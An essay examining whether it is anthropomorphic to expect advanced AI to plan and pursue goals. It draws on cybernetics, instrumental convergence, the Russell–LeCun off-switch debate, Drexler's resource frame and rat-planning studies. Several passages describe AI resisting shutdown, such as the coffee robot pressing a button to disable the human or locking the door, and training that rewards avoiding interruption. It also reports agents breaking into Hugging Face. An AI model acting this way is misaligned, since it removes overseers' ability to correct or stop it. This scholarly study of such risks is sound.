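# Is it anthropomorphic to expect advanced AI systems to plan and pursue goals?

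## What is being claimed when someone says an AI will plan toward goals?

Many arguments about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that a sufficiently capable system will aim at outcomes and work out how to reach them. Critics call this expectation anthropomorphic because, they say, people want things and make plans, and so imagine that a clever machine must do the same. Defenders answer that anything, human or not, would find difficult outcomes hard to reach without planning, so the expectation does not depend on human psychology. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) note that two of the field's best-known theses assume that AI systems will have goals of some kind, and that this assumption may deserve further scrutiny.

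The sentence "the AI will plan toward goals" combines three separate claims, and people on both sides often argue about one as though it settled the others.

- The steering claim: a capable system brings about the same outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles, whatever mechanism produces that behaviour.
- The planning claim: the system predicts the consequences of several possible actions with a model and chooses among them by the predicted outcome.
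- The standing-goal claim: there is some outcome that the system keeps pursuing across tasks and situations without anyone asking it to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come close to asserting all of them at once in *Learning to Want*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things to end up wanting things. They use "wanting" to mean acting as though one wants something, and make no claim about feelings. But the behaviour they describe includes steering reliably toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and staying "driven". Anticipating obstacles requires some form of prediction, which reliable steering by itself does not. Staying driven requires a standing goal if it means staying driven after the task is over.

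### Steering without planning

A rock rolling downhill stops in the first hollow it meets. If it instead kept changing course to get past every ravine until it reached the bottom of the mountain, people would start to describe it as behaving as if it wanted to be lower. Yudkowsky and Soares use this contrast in *The Road to Wanting* to introduce the household thermostat. The simplest kind contains two strips of different metals, welded together, that bend as the temperature changes. When the house cools to 70°F, the bent strip switches on the heater, and when the house warms to 74°F, the strip switches on the air conditioning. This keeps the house between those temperatures through a fairly wide range of weather.

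The thermostat doesn't predict what heating will do, search through alternatives or learn from results. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, the heater keeps running, because the thermostat doesn't predict that the reading should rise. The engineer who designed it did foresee what would happen when the heater came on, and anyone who credits the thermostat with that foresight is mistaking the engineer's planning for the thermostat's.

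The idea that a machine can have a purpose in this thin sense dates from the Second World War. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified the behaviour of animals and machines by a single scheme, using only their inputs and outputs. They counted behaviour as purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed to some final condition. They admitted that this was vague, and sharpened it with the concept of negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. A clock runs in an orderly way but toward no final condition. A gun may serve someone's purpose, but it works just as well when fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo uses signals from the target to correct its course, so the purpose is part of how it works. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's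 attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. He considers the essay central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguished predictive from non-predictive feedback behaviour. An amoeba only follows the source that attracts it, while a cat runs toward where the mouse is going to be. Planning involves prediction, but the cat has to make only one forecast and act on it. It need not compare several ways of catching the mouse, so pursuit can be quite effective without planning.

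### The parts of planning

To plan, a system needs a world model, which is an internal representation it uses to predict the results of its actions. It also needs a set of candidate actions, a way to score their predicted outcomes, and a way to choose an action based on the scores.

Suppose a robot in a corridor has to fetch a parcel from a locked room. It can take the key from its hook, open the door, or pick up the parcel. According to its world model, the key is available, the door opens only if the robot holds the key, and the parcel is within reach only if the door is open. A move that cannot succeed changes nothing. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible sequences of three moves. The robot runs each one through the model and scores it 1 if the model predicts that the robot will end up holding the parcel, and 0 otherwise. Only taking the key, then opening the door, then picking up the parcel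 scores 1. So the robot starts by taking the key, even though its scoring rule gives no points for having the key.

A system's horizon is the distance, in steps or in time, between an action and the outcome the system chooses it for. With a horizon of one or two moves, this robot would score every sequence 0 and would have no reason to go for the key. A horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but too short for chess. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a standard way to measure the horizon. Suppose a system receives rewards, which are numbers that signal how well it is doing, and counts a reward *i* steps away at γ^*i* times its face value, where γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which here is 20 steps.

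The robot could also do its job without planning. It could follow a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each situation and can take the form of a table, a network or a procedure. Three instructions would be enough: if the door is open, pick up the parcel; if it is shut and you hold the key, open it; otherwise, take the key. A robot with this policy fetches the parcel every time, and if a passer-by shuts the door, it opens the door again. It steers toward the parcel without predicting anything. An observer might watch this robot and the planner for weeks without telling them apart. They would behave differently if someone left the door shut but unlocked and updated the planner's model to match. The planner would go straight in, while the other robot would still walk to the hook for the key.

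Reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when reward has followed them, can produce a policy with or without planning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* defines planning broadly, as any computation that uses a model to produce or improve a policy. The chapter compares learners in a maze with 47 positions and a reward at the exit. A learner that used only its real moves needed about 25 attempts to find a near-optimal route. One that also rehearsed 50 simulated moves from its own model after each real move needed three. Both ended up with much the same table of values for finding the exit. A policy trained on the results of earlier planning, so that the system does little or no search when it acts, is called an amortised policy. A system's training can therefore involve planning even if the system does not plan when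 it acts.

The systems now at the centre of the dispute are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training) that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. It is a policy in the sense just given, since it takes the text so far and produces what comes next, but it may or may not contain anything that amounts to a world model and a comparison of candidates. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report, describes AI agents as systems that can plan, and "reasoning" models as ones that generate and compare several outcomes before settling on an answer. This resembles the robot's procedure, but comparing possible answers to a question is not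 quite the same as predicting what each answer would cause in the world.

### Planning without a standing goal

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to make this point in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage, in which he grants that the software is far better than he is at planning routes but denies that it has any "utility" it seeks to maximise. A route planner has all the parts of planning. It uses a street map as its model, generates possible routes, scores them by travel time and chooses the best. But it does not try to get anyone to set out, and it has no further aim once the driver closes the app.

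A sceptic might object that the route planner is too easy a case, since it only displays a plan and somebody else does the driving. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a stricter notion, "agentic planning", which requires a system to use a model of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then to carry them out. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify unless it does so to promote an objective of its own. Self-driving cars do qualify in his view, as do DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo and MuZero. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that a system may plan in this sense when given a task, but have no ongoing objectives when it has no task. An example is a car that plans a route to the airport, drives there and then sits in the car park.

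Suppose an office assistant built on a language model repairs a billing program on Monday and summarises correspondence on Tuesday. If on both days it also took steps, unasked, to prevent the company from replacing it, that would be evidence of a standing goal, because it would be pursuing the same end during different tasks. Skill at the repair would not be enough evidence, however much foresight the repair took.

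Persistence does not require planning. The amoeba in the 1943 essay follows what attracts it without instruction or a forecast. A thermostat holds the same temperature band all year, though it has only one task, so its aim has no other tasks to carry over into. The route planner plans but does not steer, since the driver corrects for a missed turn. A system can therefore fit one of the three claims without fitting all of them.

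### Where the assumption came from

The 1943 essay gave engineers a respectable way to speak of purpose in machines, but it made no prediction about intelligent machines. Legg and Hutter later made the link between intelligence and goals explicit. They distilled definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into a single one, in which intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version, the agent is simply a function π from its interaction history to its next action, and its goal is to gather as much reward as it can.

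This definition does not require an agent to plan or to have a lasting goal of its own. It places no restriction on how the agent works, so a gigantic table of responses could in principle score as well as a planner. The environment determines what earns reward, so an agent could also score well by pursuing whatever each test rewarded, without carrying any goal from one test to the next.

The definition also invites a circular argument. If "intelligent" means "good at achieving goals", then intelligent systems pursue goals by definition, and nothing follows about the systems that a company will actually build. A machine that proved hard theorems while pursuing nothing would fall outside the definition, but that would not make it impossible, useless or safe. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense with no objective at all, but they set the case aside because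 such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That is reasonable when designing a test, but it would not show that capable machines must have aims of their own, since a user can supply an objective with each question and observe the intelligence that way. Their survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), includes several definitions that mention no goals, among them the ability to solve hard problems and the ability to process information properly in a complex environment.

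Computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument about the dangers of AI starts from goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in conference proceedings the following year, holds that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources. In the conference talk, whose transcript appeared as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a chess robot that resists being switched off because it could then no longer play chess. But he had begun by defining an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal through the actions most likely to accomplish it, so his argument assumed a goal from the start. His later condensed version, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), states this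 condition explicitly, opening with the words "If your goal is to play good chess".

Whether being switched off interferes with a system's goal depends on what the goal is. A robot that scores outcomes by the chess it will play over the coming years would score being switched off poorly, because it can't play while off. Being switched off doesn't affect the score for a program that evaluates only the current position and stops once it has reported a move.

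The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual name and form. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that achieving certain things would raise an agent's chance of realising its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Two examples are staying in existence and keeping one's present final goals unchanged. Bostrom limits the reasoning about self-preservation to agents whose final goals extend some way into the future. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so planning is part of his definition, much as goals are part of Legg and Hutter's. The thesis describes what follows if a system has a lasting goal and reasons well about means, but it gives no reason to think that a given system has such a goal.

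Carlsmith improved on this by separating the assumptions. His "advanced capability" condition concerns only performance. The system must outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering or political strategy. Agentic planning is a separate premise, and a system could meet the capability condition without it. To count as planning, a system only has to do something close enough to using a model to choose actions by their outcomes that one can predict its behaviour on that basis. It need not maximise a mathematical function, plan in all circumstances, or have long-term or constant objectives. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling down hills do not qualify. Carlsmith left open whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, does, because the text it produced need not reveal whether producing it involved anything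 like planning.

### When the attribution is anthropomorphic

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits to something without evidence that it has them. Several people accused of it have warned against it themselves. Bostrom opens his paper with a section on avoiding it, using Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The covers assume that the monster would share human tastes. Bostrom argues that an artificial mind need not care about food, status or offspring, and that its sole final goal might be to count the grains of sand on an island. He also objects to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. Nobody would say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so serves many of their other goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that Bostrom urges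 humility about a superintelligence's goals but not about the means it would use to reach them. Some critics think that assumptions from human psychology return in these claims about means. Bales and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that such assumptions are what make the convergence thesis appealing.

Because the definition includes the phrase "without evidence", whether a statement about an AI system is anthropomorphic depends on the grounds for it. Saying that a chess program looks several moves ahead is not anthropomorphic, even though people also plan, because the phrase describes what the program's code does. Nothing comparable in a car supports the complaint that it did not want to start. The same evidence can also support one claim about a machine better than another. Repeated success from varied starting points supports the claim that a system steers.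 It is much weaker evidence that the system compares predicted outcomes, and it may be no evidence of what the system would pursue without a task. The 2026 paper *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* draws a related distinction between systems that merely appear to have goals and those with a mechanism that stores and stabilises them, and proposes to tell them apart by intervening on the system. Denials need grounds as well. Mechanomorphism, the assumption that a machine must have the limits of a stereotypical machine, such as rigidity, is also an attribution without evidence.

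## What do critics say is being projected from humans onto machines?

Critics who call it anthropomorphic to expect advanced AI systems to plan and pursue goals differ on what is being projected. Some mean drives, such as the urge to dominate or to stay alive. Others mean the whole pattern of life that evolution gave organisms, or the rational agent of economics, or only the use of words like "want" and "goal" for a program. These objections rule out different things, so someone can deny that a machine will crave power and still expect it to plan.

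### Drives to dominate and survive

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and holds that the goal has to come from somewhere else. He attributes despots' ambitions to natural selection in one species of primate, a history that machines don't share. Pinker found it telling that many technology prophets never imagine AI developing "along female lines", fully able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone. In a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he describes the mistake as confusing intelligence with motivation.

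*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a *Scientific American* article by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, applies the same reasoning to survival. Natural selection built the goals of survival and reproduction into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms, but AI systems never went through that process. Zador and LeCun also argue that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live largely alone and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate.

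The animal comparisons are good evidence that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. They don't bear on whether an intelligent machine would plan, and none of these three critics denies that it would. Zador and LeCun write that intelligence in a machine "can serve whatever goals we set for it", which assumes that the machine will work toward goals. Their objection applies only to one part of the standing-goal claim, that dominance and survival arise as goals by themselves, and not to the steering or planning claims.

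### The coffee argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, thinks the evolutionary point misses the danger. He had told *Vanity Fair* that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A robot with that errand therefore has a reason to keep running even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. When LeCun posted the 2019 article on Facebook, Russell restated the argument in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the long exchange that followed.

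Russell used a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state and gives a fixed reward. The robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a 1 in 100 chance of stopping the robot, the expected reward is 0.99 if the robot leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so the best plan includes pressing it. The same holds for any probability above zero, provided that pressing the button doesn't reduce the robot's reward. The robot feels no hatred, and its reward includes nothing for survival.

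LeCun replied that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and then anyone can turn it off. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms, and rather incompetent not to provide a way to add more terms later. If all that failed, he argued, people could physically attack the machine or build a second one specialised in stopping it. Zador questioned whether killing humans was optimal, since a robot that attacks people risks retaliation. He said it solves the robot's problem in the way that X = 642 and Y = −638 solves X + Y = 4.

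A safeguard term is easy to add to the toy example. With a penalty of 10, pressing the button is worth −9, so the robot doesn't press it. But suppose the robot could also lock the kitchen door to keep the human from the switch. The penalty covers only the button, so locking the door is worth 1 and the robot does it. Russell worries that nobody can list all such actions in advance. Zador had suggested that a sufficiently powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing people, and Russell answered that he wanted to avoid that too.

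Both sides made concessions. LeCun did not dispute that the robot in Russell's example would press the button, but he thought that only "a fantasy world" would contain people clever enough to build such a machine and foolish enough to give it that objective. He agreed that good objectives are hard to design, and that people must be able to update a machine's objectives because nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives. Zador agreed that nobody has yet solved how to align machines' values with human ones. Russell limited his claim to systems that optimise a fixed, known objective, and proposed that people stop building AI that way. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, thought the remaining dispute was about whether people could handle misaligned objectives. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9% chance of success,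 while Russell would not.

LeCun also said that developers train AI systems in advance to optimise an objective, and that the systems then carry out the task without regard to that objective. Such a system follows a policy and need not plan. It could still learn to press the button if its training included the human and the button, because attempts that included pressing would earn more reward on average. But a robot that had never encountered the button in training would have to work out that the human might stop it and that the button would prevent this. So in unfamiliar situations, the coffee argument depends on the planning claim.

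The argument doesn't establish the standing-goal claim, as LeCun's remark about the delivered coffee shows. A robot sent on a single errand has a reason to avoid being switched off only until the errand is done. A robot whose job is to keep an office supplied with coffee has that reason for as long as the job lasts, but a person gave it that standing goal.

Critics have since looked for counterexamples. In *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a debate published by the Future of Life Institute, Pinker observed that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a honeybee dies when it stings. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an essay on the Human Progress website, the philosopher Maarten Boudry adds that no chess engine resists a reboot when it is about to deliver mate. But neither the phone nor the chess engine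 has a model of the world in which someone might switch it off, so neither resembles Russell's robot. The bee is a better example, because its death can serve the colony. Russell's argument can accommodate the bee, since it gives a machine a reason to survive only where survival serves the goal.

Boudry's practical suggestion is stronger than his chess example. He proposes that designers make every goal conditional, so that a system pursues it only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. They would also set the reward to zero if the system resisted shutdown in any way. In the toy example, this would stop the robot from pressing the button, and also from locking the door if the reward function counted a locked door as resistance. But a designer who needs these conditions accepts that a capable planner might resist shutdown without them.

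Pinker granted that a powerful optimiser with a single goal would be dangerous, but thought that pursuing one goal regardless of everything else would be unintelligent. Russell replied that any number of goals still amount to one ranking of possible futures, and that this ranking will leave out things people care about but never thought to mention, such as the colour of the sky. Russell also said that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, and that he knew of no serious thinker on the subject who attributed the danger to a will to dominate. Pinker's 2015 criticism on this point therefore applies more to the films than to Russell.

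### LeCun's own planning machines

In 2019 LeCun told Russell that nobody had a good design for an autonomous, objective-driven machine that could come up with new strategies in the real world. Designing one has since become his main project. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) calls for machines that reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe", and notes that objectives, or drives, govern the behaviour of humans and animals. In a Paris talk partly transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he asks for systems that plan their actions "so as to fulfill an objective" and are safe by design, unlike language models, which depend on fine-tuning for safety. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of another session, reports that he expects built-in guardrails to make such systems about as safe as careful engineering and regulation have made aeroplanes.

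LeCun describes planning in the full sense. In a published conversation about how AI could help science (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains that a chemist with a good predictive model could search for the interventions that would give a compound a desired property. The interventions are the candidate actions, the model predicts their results, and those results are scored against the desired property. His company, AMI Labs, advertises systems that "can reason and plan" and are controllable.

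LeCun still held this combination of views in October 2026. *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that in Seoul on 12 October he predicted that the next breakthrough would come from world models of the physical environment. He also said that engineers could control the risks of more autonomous systems through better architecture and security. Earlier that month he had told *Fortune* that he had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents with AI agents, including the July hack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he blamed "leaky" test environments and said that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do.

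If he is right about the hack, it involved no survival instinct or ambition. It would also be an example of what Russell warned about, a system with an assigned task taking a harmful route that its designers failed to block. LeCun and Russell disagree about how easily engineers can block such routes, but neither thinks it anthropomorphic to expect machines that plan toward objectives.

### The pattern of an evolved organism

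The desire to stay alive is not unique to humans, and Boudry and Simon Friederich suggest in *The Selfish Machine* that "biomorphism" may be a better word than "anthropomorphism" for attributing a hunger for power to AI. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, develops this broader objection in *The Resource Frame* (2026). He uses "creature frame" for the expectation that any genuinely intelligent system will pursue its own goals, preserve itself and resist constraints. He recommends a "resource frame" instead, in which AI is a pool of capabilities that people can shape, combine and direct.

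His argument is based on what each process selects. Evolution selects whole organisms, which either survive to reproduce or don't. Each one descends from an unbroken physical chain of copied DNA billions of years long, so staying alive came before every other ability. Training an AI system selects parameters, the numbers inside a network, by keeping the adjustments that reduce errors on a task. Researchers choose architectures, training procedures and data by similar standards of usefulness. None of these standards rewards a system for persisting. An organism that dies early contributes nothing further to evolution, while a network that performs badly halfway through training still carries information that leads to a better one.

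Much of what an organism needs is therefore optional for AI. A system does not have to reproduce, because developers can copy it. They can also update it from outside, or start it for one brief task and then stop it. Separate copies can share what each has learned, so knowledge can persist even if no individual copy does. Drexler says that current systems show "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. He compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, which people selected for usefulness and appeal, often making them less fit for life in the wild.

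Drexler claims that basic survival drives don't emerge by default from present methods of development, and that people can organise highly capable AI so that it remains steerable. He does not deny that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, and he accepts the arguments for instrumental convergence for systems that really act on final goals. Nor does he claim that AI is free of serious risks or that capable systems are automatically safe.

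One weakness is that training for task performance can reward persistence indirectly. Suppose developers train an agent on day-long jobs, interrupt some of them at random, and give no reward for unfinished work. Parameters that lead the agent to avoid interruptions will earn more reward, so training will favour them even though nobody made persistence an objective. Drexler allows for this possibility in a footnote that lists ways self-preserving behaviour could arise, including reinforcement learning and imitation of human conduct in training text. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on conditions that people can change.

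Another reply is that natural selection may come to act on AI. According to Boudry, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks competition between developers already subjects AI systems to natural selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that developers still decide which systems to copy, as breeders do. But Boudry concedes that systems that replicated on their own outside human control could evolve a robust tendency to preserve themselves, and he supports a ban on releasing them.

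Drexler also argues that the burden of proof is lopsided. Anyone who says that dangerous autonomy emerges in every sufficiently capable system has to show it for all of them, while he needs only one workable way to build capable systems without it. This is a good answer to the claim that such autonomy is inevitable, but it doesn't establish what companies will build, and a safe design helps only if developers choose it. Richard Mallah made a related point in the 2019 exchange, warning of strong economic pressure to sell AI before it is safe enough.

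Building on Drexler, Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that people confuse two meanings of "goal". Evolved creatures have non-negotiable drives that hold across contexts and belong to a self that tries to stay in existence, while programs have narrow, context-dependent targets that involve no self. The distinction is useful, but it leaves out an agent that pursues an assigned target for a long time and works around obstacles. A reader commented under the essay that agents already pursue goals over increasingly long periods. Such an agent would fit the steering claim, and probably the planning claim, without having anything like an animal's drives. Drexler and Boudry instead give a reason to doubt that it would have standing goals by default.

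### The model of the rational agent

Drexler regards even the abstract rational agent, which chooses the action with the best expected outcome, as anthropomorphic, because people invented it as an idealised model of human actors. If he is right, an argument about AI could be anthropomorphic even if it never mentions instincts or emotions.

He is certainly right about the history, since the people who developed the model all had human decisions in mind. In his debate with Pinker, Russell traces it back to Aristotle, who described a planner that works backwards from a goal and held that people deliberate about means rather than ends. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Pascal, Fermat and others later added probability, and Bernoulli added utility, a measure of how much an outcome is worth to someone.

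The General Problem Solver, one of the first planning programs, drew even more directly on human thinking. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw developed it in the late 1950s, using records of people thinking aloud as they worked through logic problems. These people tended to compare what they had with what they wanted, then look for a step that would reduce the difference. The program did the same, and if it could not yet take a step, it made the missing condition a subgoal. If the robot that has to fetch a parcel from a locked room used this method, it would start from the fact that it isn't holding the parcel. It would have to open the door before it could pick up the parcel, and it would need the key to open the door, so it would take the key first.

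This procedure works whether or not the robot resembles a student solving a logic problem, because anything going through a locked door has to meet the same conditions. The program also solved puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs.

The method was still less general than its name suggested. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* cites the Sussman anomaly, a puzzle with three blocks. Block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the aim is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that handles one subgoal at a time has trouble with either order. If it puts A on B first, it has to take A off again to move B onto C. If it puts B on C first, A is trapped under both. A planner that checks every sequence of three moves finds the solution, which is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. Few people would solve the puzzle by listing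 every sequence, but doing so is still planning.

The blocks puzzle exposes a fault in the method regardless of where the method came from. The human origin of the rational agent idea should likewise carry little, if any, weight in judging it. Pascal and Fermat worked out probabilities for gamblers, and physicists now use the same mathematics for gases. An idea that began as a description of people may apply only to people, but showing that requires finding the feature that limits it.

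Drexler does have such features in mind. The usual model describes a single actor with one point of view, one sequence of actions, and preferences already in place. Russell makes a similar observation about von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, which requires an agent's preferences to be consistent but does not address how the agent came by them. The assumption is natural for people, who bring their preferences from one situation to the next. But anyone who takes lasting preferences for granted when applying the model to an AI system has assumed the standing-goal claim without evidence, and the charge of anthropomorphism is fair. Some theorists instead try to derive stable preferences from theorems about rational choice. Comparing predicted outcomes does not require assuming lasting preferences, since a user can supply the preferences along with the task.

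### Words that promise too much

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, complained about his colleagues' vocabulary in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics*, he used that term for giving parts of a program names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL without evidence that they do what the names suggest. He suggested giving the part a meaningless name, like G0034, and seeing whether anyone could still tell that it implemented understanding. He thought the General Problem Solver's name had caused "a lot of needless excitement and distraction", and proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

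The parcel robot with a world model passes McDermott's test for planning. If we rename its goal G0034, the program still chooses its moves by their predicted results, so it skips the key when the door is unlocked. Saying that the robot wants parcels suggests more, for instance that it will look for another one tomorrow, and nothing in the program supports that.

In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow makes a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that a computer is a Turing machine, which follows simple instructions as it reads input and memory and produces output. It can be so complex that no one can work out its behaviour from its code, but he warns against taking that ignorance as evidence of desires. He says that a computer's seemingly goal-oriented behaviour is "a property of its training", and that treating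 computing systems as agents "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

Commenters on the post objected that human brains may also only compute, in which case a system can follow simple instructions at the lowest level and still have goals at a higher one. The parcel robot follows instructions too, and some of them compare predicted outcomes. Behaviour also still matters when it comes from training. If training has produced a system that keeps finding ways around obstacles, people can rely on it to do so, or be harmed by it, whatever they call it. Fortnow's point about Turing machines would apply equally to a chess program, so it cannot show that a system doesn't steer or plan. He has a stronger case when he asks for a mechanism before anyone credits a machine with preferences of its own.

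Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book, reply that they use "wanting" only to describe behaviour. *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* answers its own question "probably not". To predict a strong chess program, they advise asking which move gives it the best chance of winning, rather than imagining a human opponent or an automaton. They expect AI systems to act as though they want things because "want-like behavior helps with winning", and they call it foolish to infer wants from a language model's skill at imitating people.

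*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* also accuses sceptics of a twin error, which it calls mechanomorphism. Its main example is Garry Kasparov, who said in 1989, as world chess champion, that no machine would ever beat him, because machines lacked intuition and imagination. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue gave up a pawn against him in a way he had thought impossible for a computer, since he believed computers could not see the long-term effects of such a move. He won that match but lost the next one, in 1997. Deep Blue judged positions in only a simple way, but by searching through enormous numbers of them it found moves that Kasparov thought wonderful. It did so without any passion for chess, whereas a human player who lost that passion would probably stop winning.

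Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same standard to arguments that favour their own conclusion. They reject the idea that AI systems will turn on people out of resentment at unpaid work, because that assumes the systems have human emotions. They also reject the idea that a machine would destroy humanity blindly, like a runaway lawnmower, because a system good at predicting the world would know what its operators had meant.

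Deep Blue is a fair counterexample to the claim that planning requires human feelings. It planned how to reach checkmate, and in the behavioural sense it "wanted" to win, but only while the game lasted. The disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares expect involves an AI "pursuing ends of its own". That requires a goal that lasts beyond a single task, and Deep Blue is no evidence that an AI would have one.

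## Is planning a distinctively human ability?

If only people could plan, there would be some reason to call it anthropomorphic to expect machines to plan. We can check whether other animals plan, but behaviour that looks farsighted can come from instinct or habit. A bear that hibernates before a winter famine need not know that winter is coming. Yong (2008) points out in *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* that such animals are most likely reacting to present signals that the seasons are about to change. Evidence of planning has to come from experiments in which instinct or habit would lead the animal to do something else.

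### Plans and habits in rats

In the 1980s the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues developed a test of this kind, called outcome devaluation. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then gives the rat the same food and injects the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, so it comes to dislike the food. Finally the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces anything.

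Pressing no longer produces food, so the rat can't learn directly that pressing now leads to something nasty. If it presses less, it must have combined two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of how rats learn mazes, explains that researchers call this behaviour goal-directed. A rat that presses as much as before is acting out of habit. It has learned to press when it sees the lever, and the illness did not change that response.

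Rats act both out of habit and in pursuit of goals. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes an experiment in which two levers had delivered different foods. The experimenters let the rats eat their fill of one food, then watched them for five minutes with both levers disconnected. The rats pressed less on the lever for that food, whatever drug treatment they had received earlier. In contrast, *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that pressed a lever as much as before for a food that had made them ill. They had learned to dislike the food, since they went to the food tray less often. Ordinary practice can also turn a goal-directed action into a habit, according to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*.

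Like leaving the door unlocked for the parcel robot, devaluation tests whether an agent is following a fixed policy, but it changes what an outcome is worth rather than how to reach it. A rat that chooses correctly between two levers is comparing actions by their predicted results, although it looks only one step ahead.

### Routes that a rat is about to take

Researchers have looked for longer plans in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Many neurons there are place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot, so researchers can work out where the animal is by recording enough of them. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded up to 250 neurons at once in four rats. The rats searched for liquid chocolate in an arena two metres square with 36 small wells. On each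 trial, a rat had to find chocolate in an unpredictable well, and could then get more from a "home" well, which the experimenters kept in the same place all day and moved the next day.

When a rat paused, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence, as if the rat were running along a path. The sequences lasted about a tenth of a second and covered 40 centimetres to 2 metres of the arena. When the rat was away from home, they ended at the home well far more often than anywhere else, and they matched the route the rat was about to take much better than the one it had just taken. This was true even in the first 19 trials of each day, when every trip home began from a different well, so the rat could not be repeating an earlier journey. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the sequences matched that route instead.

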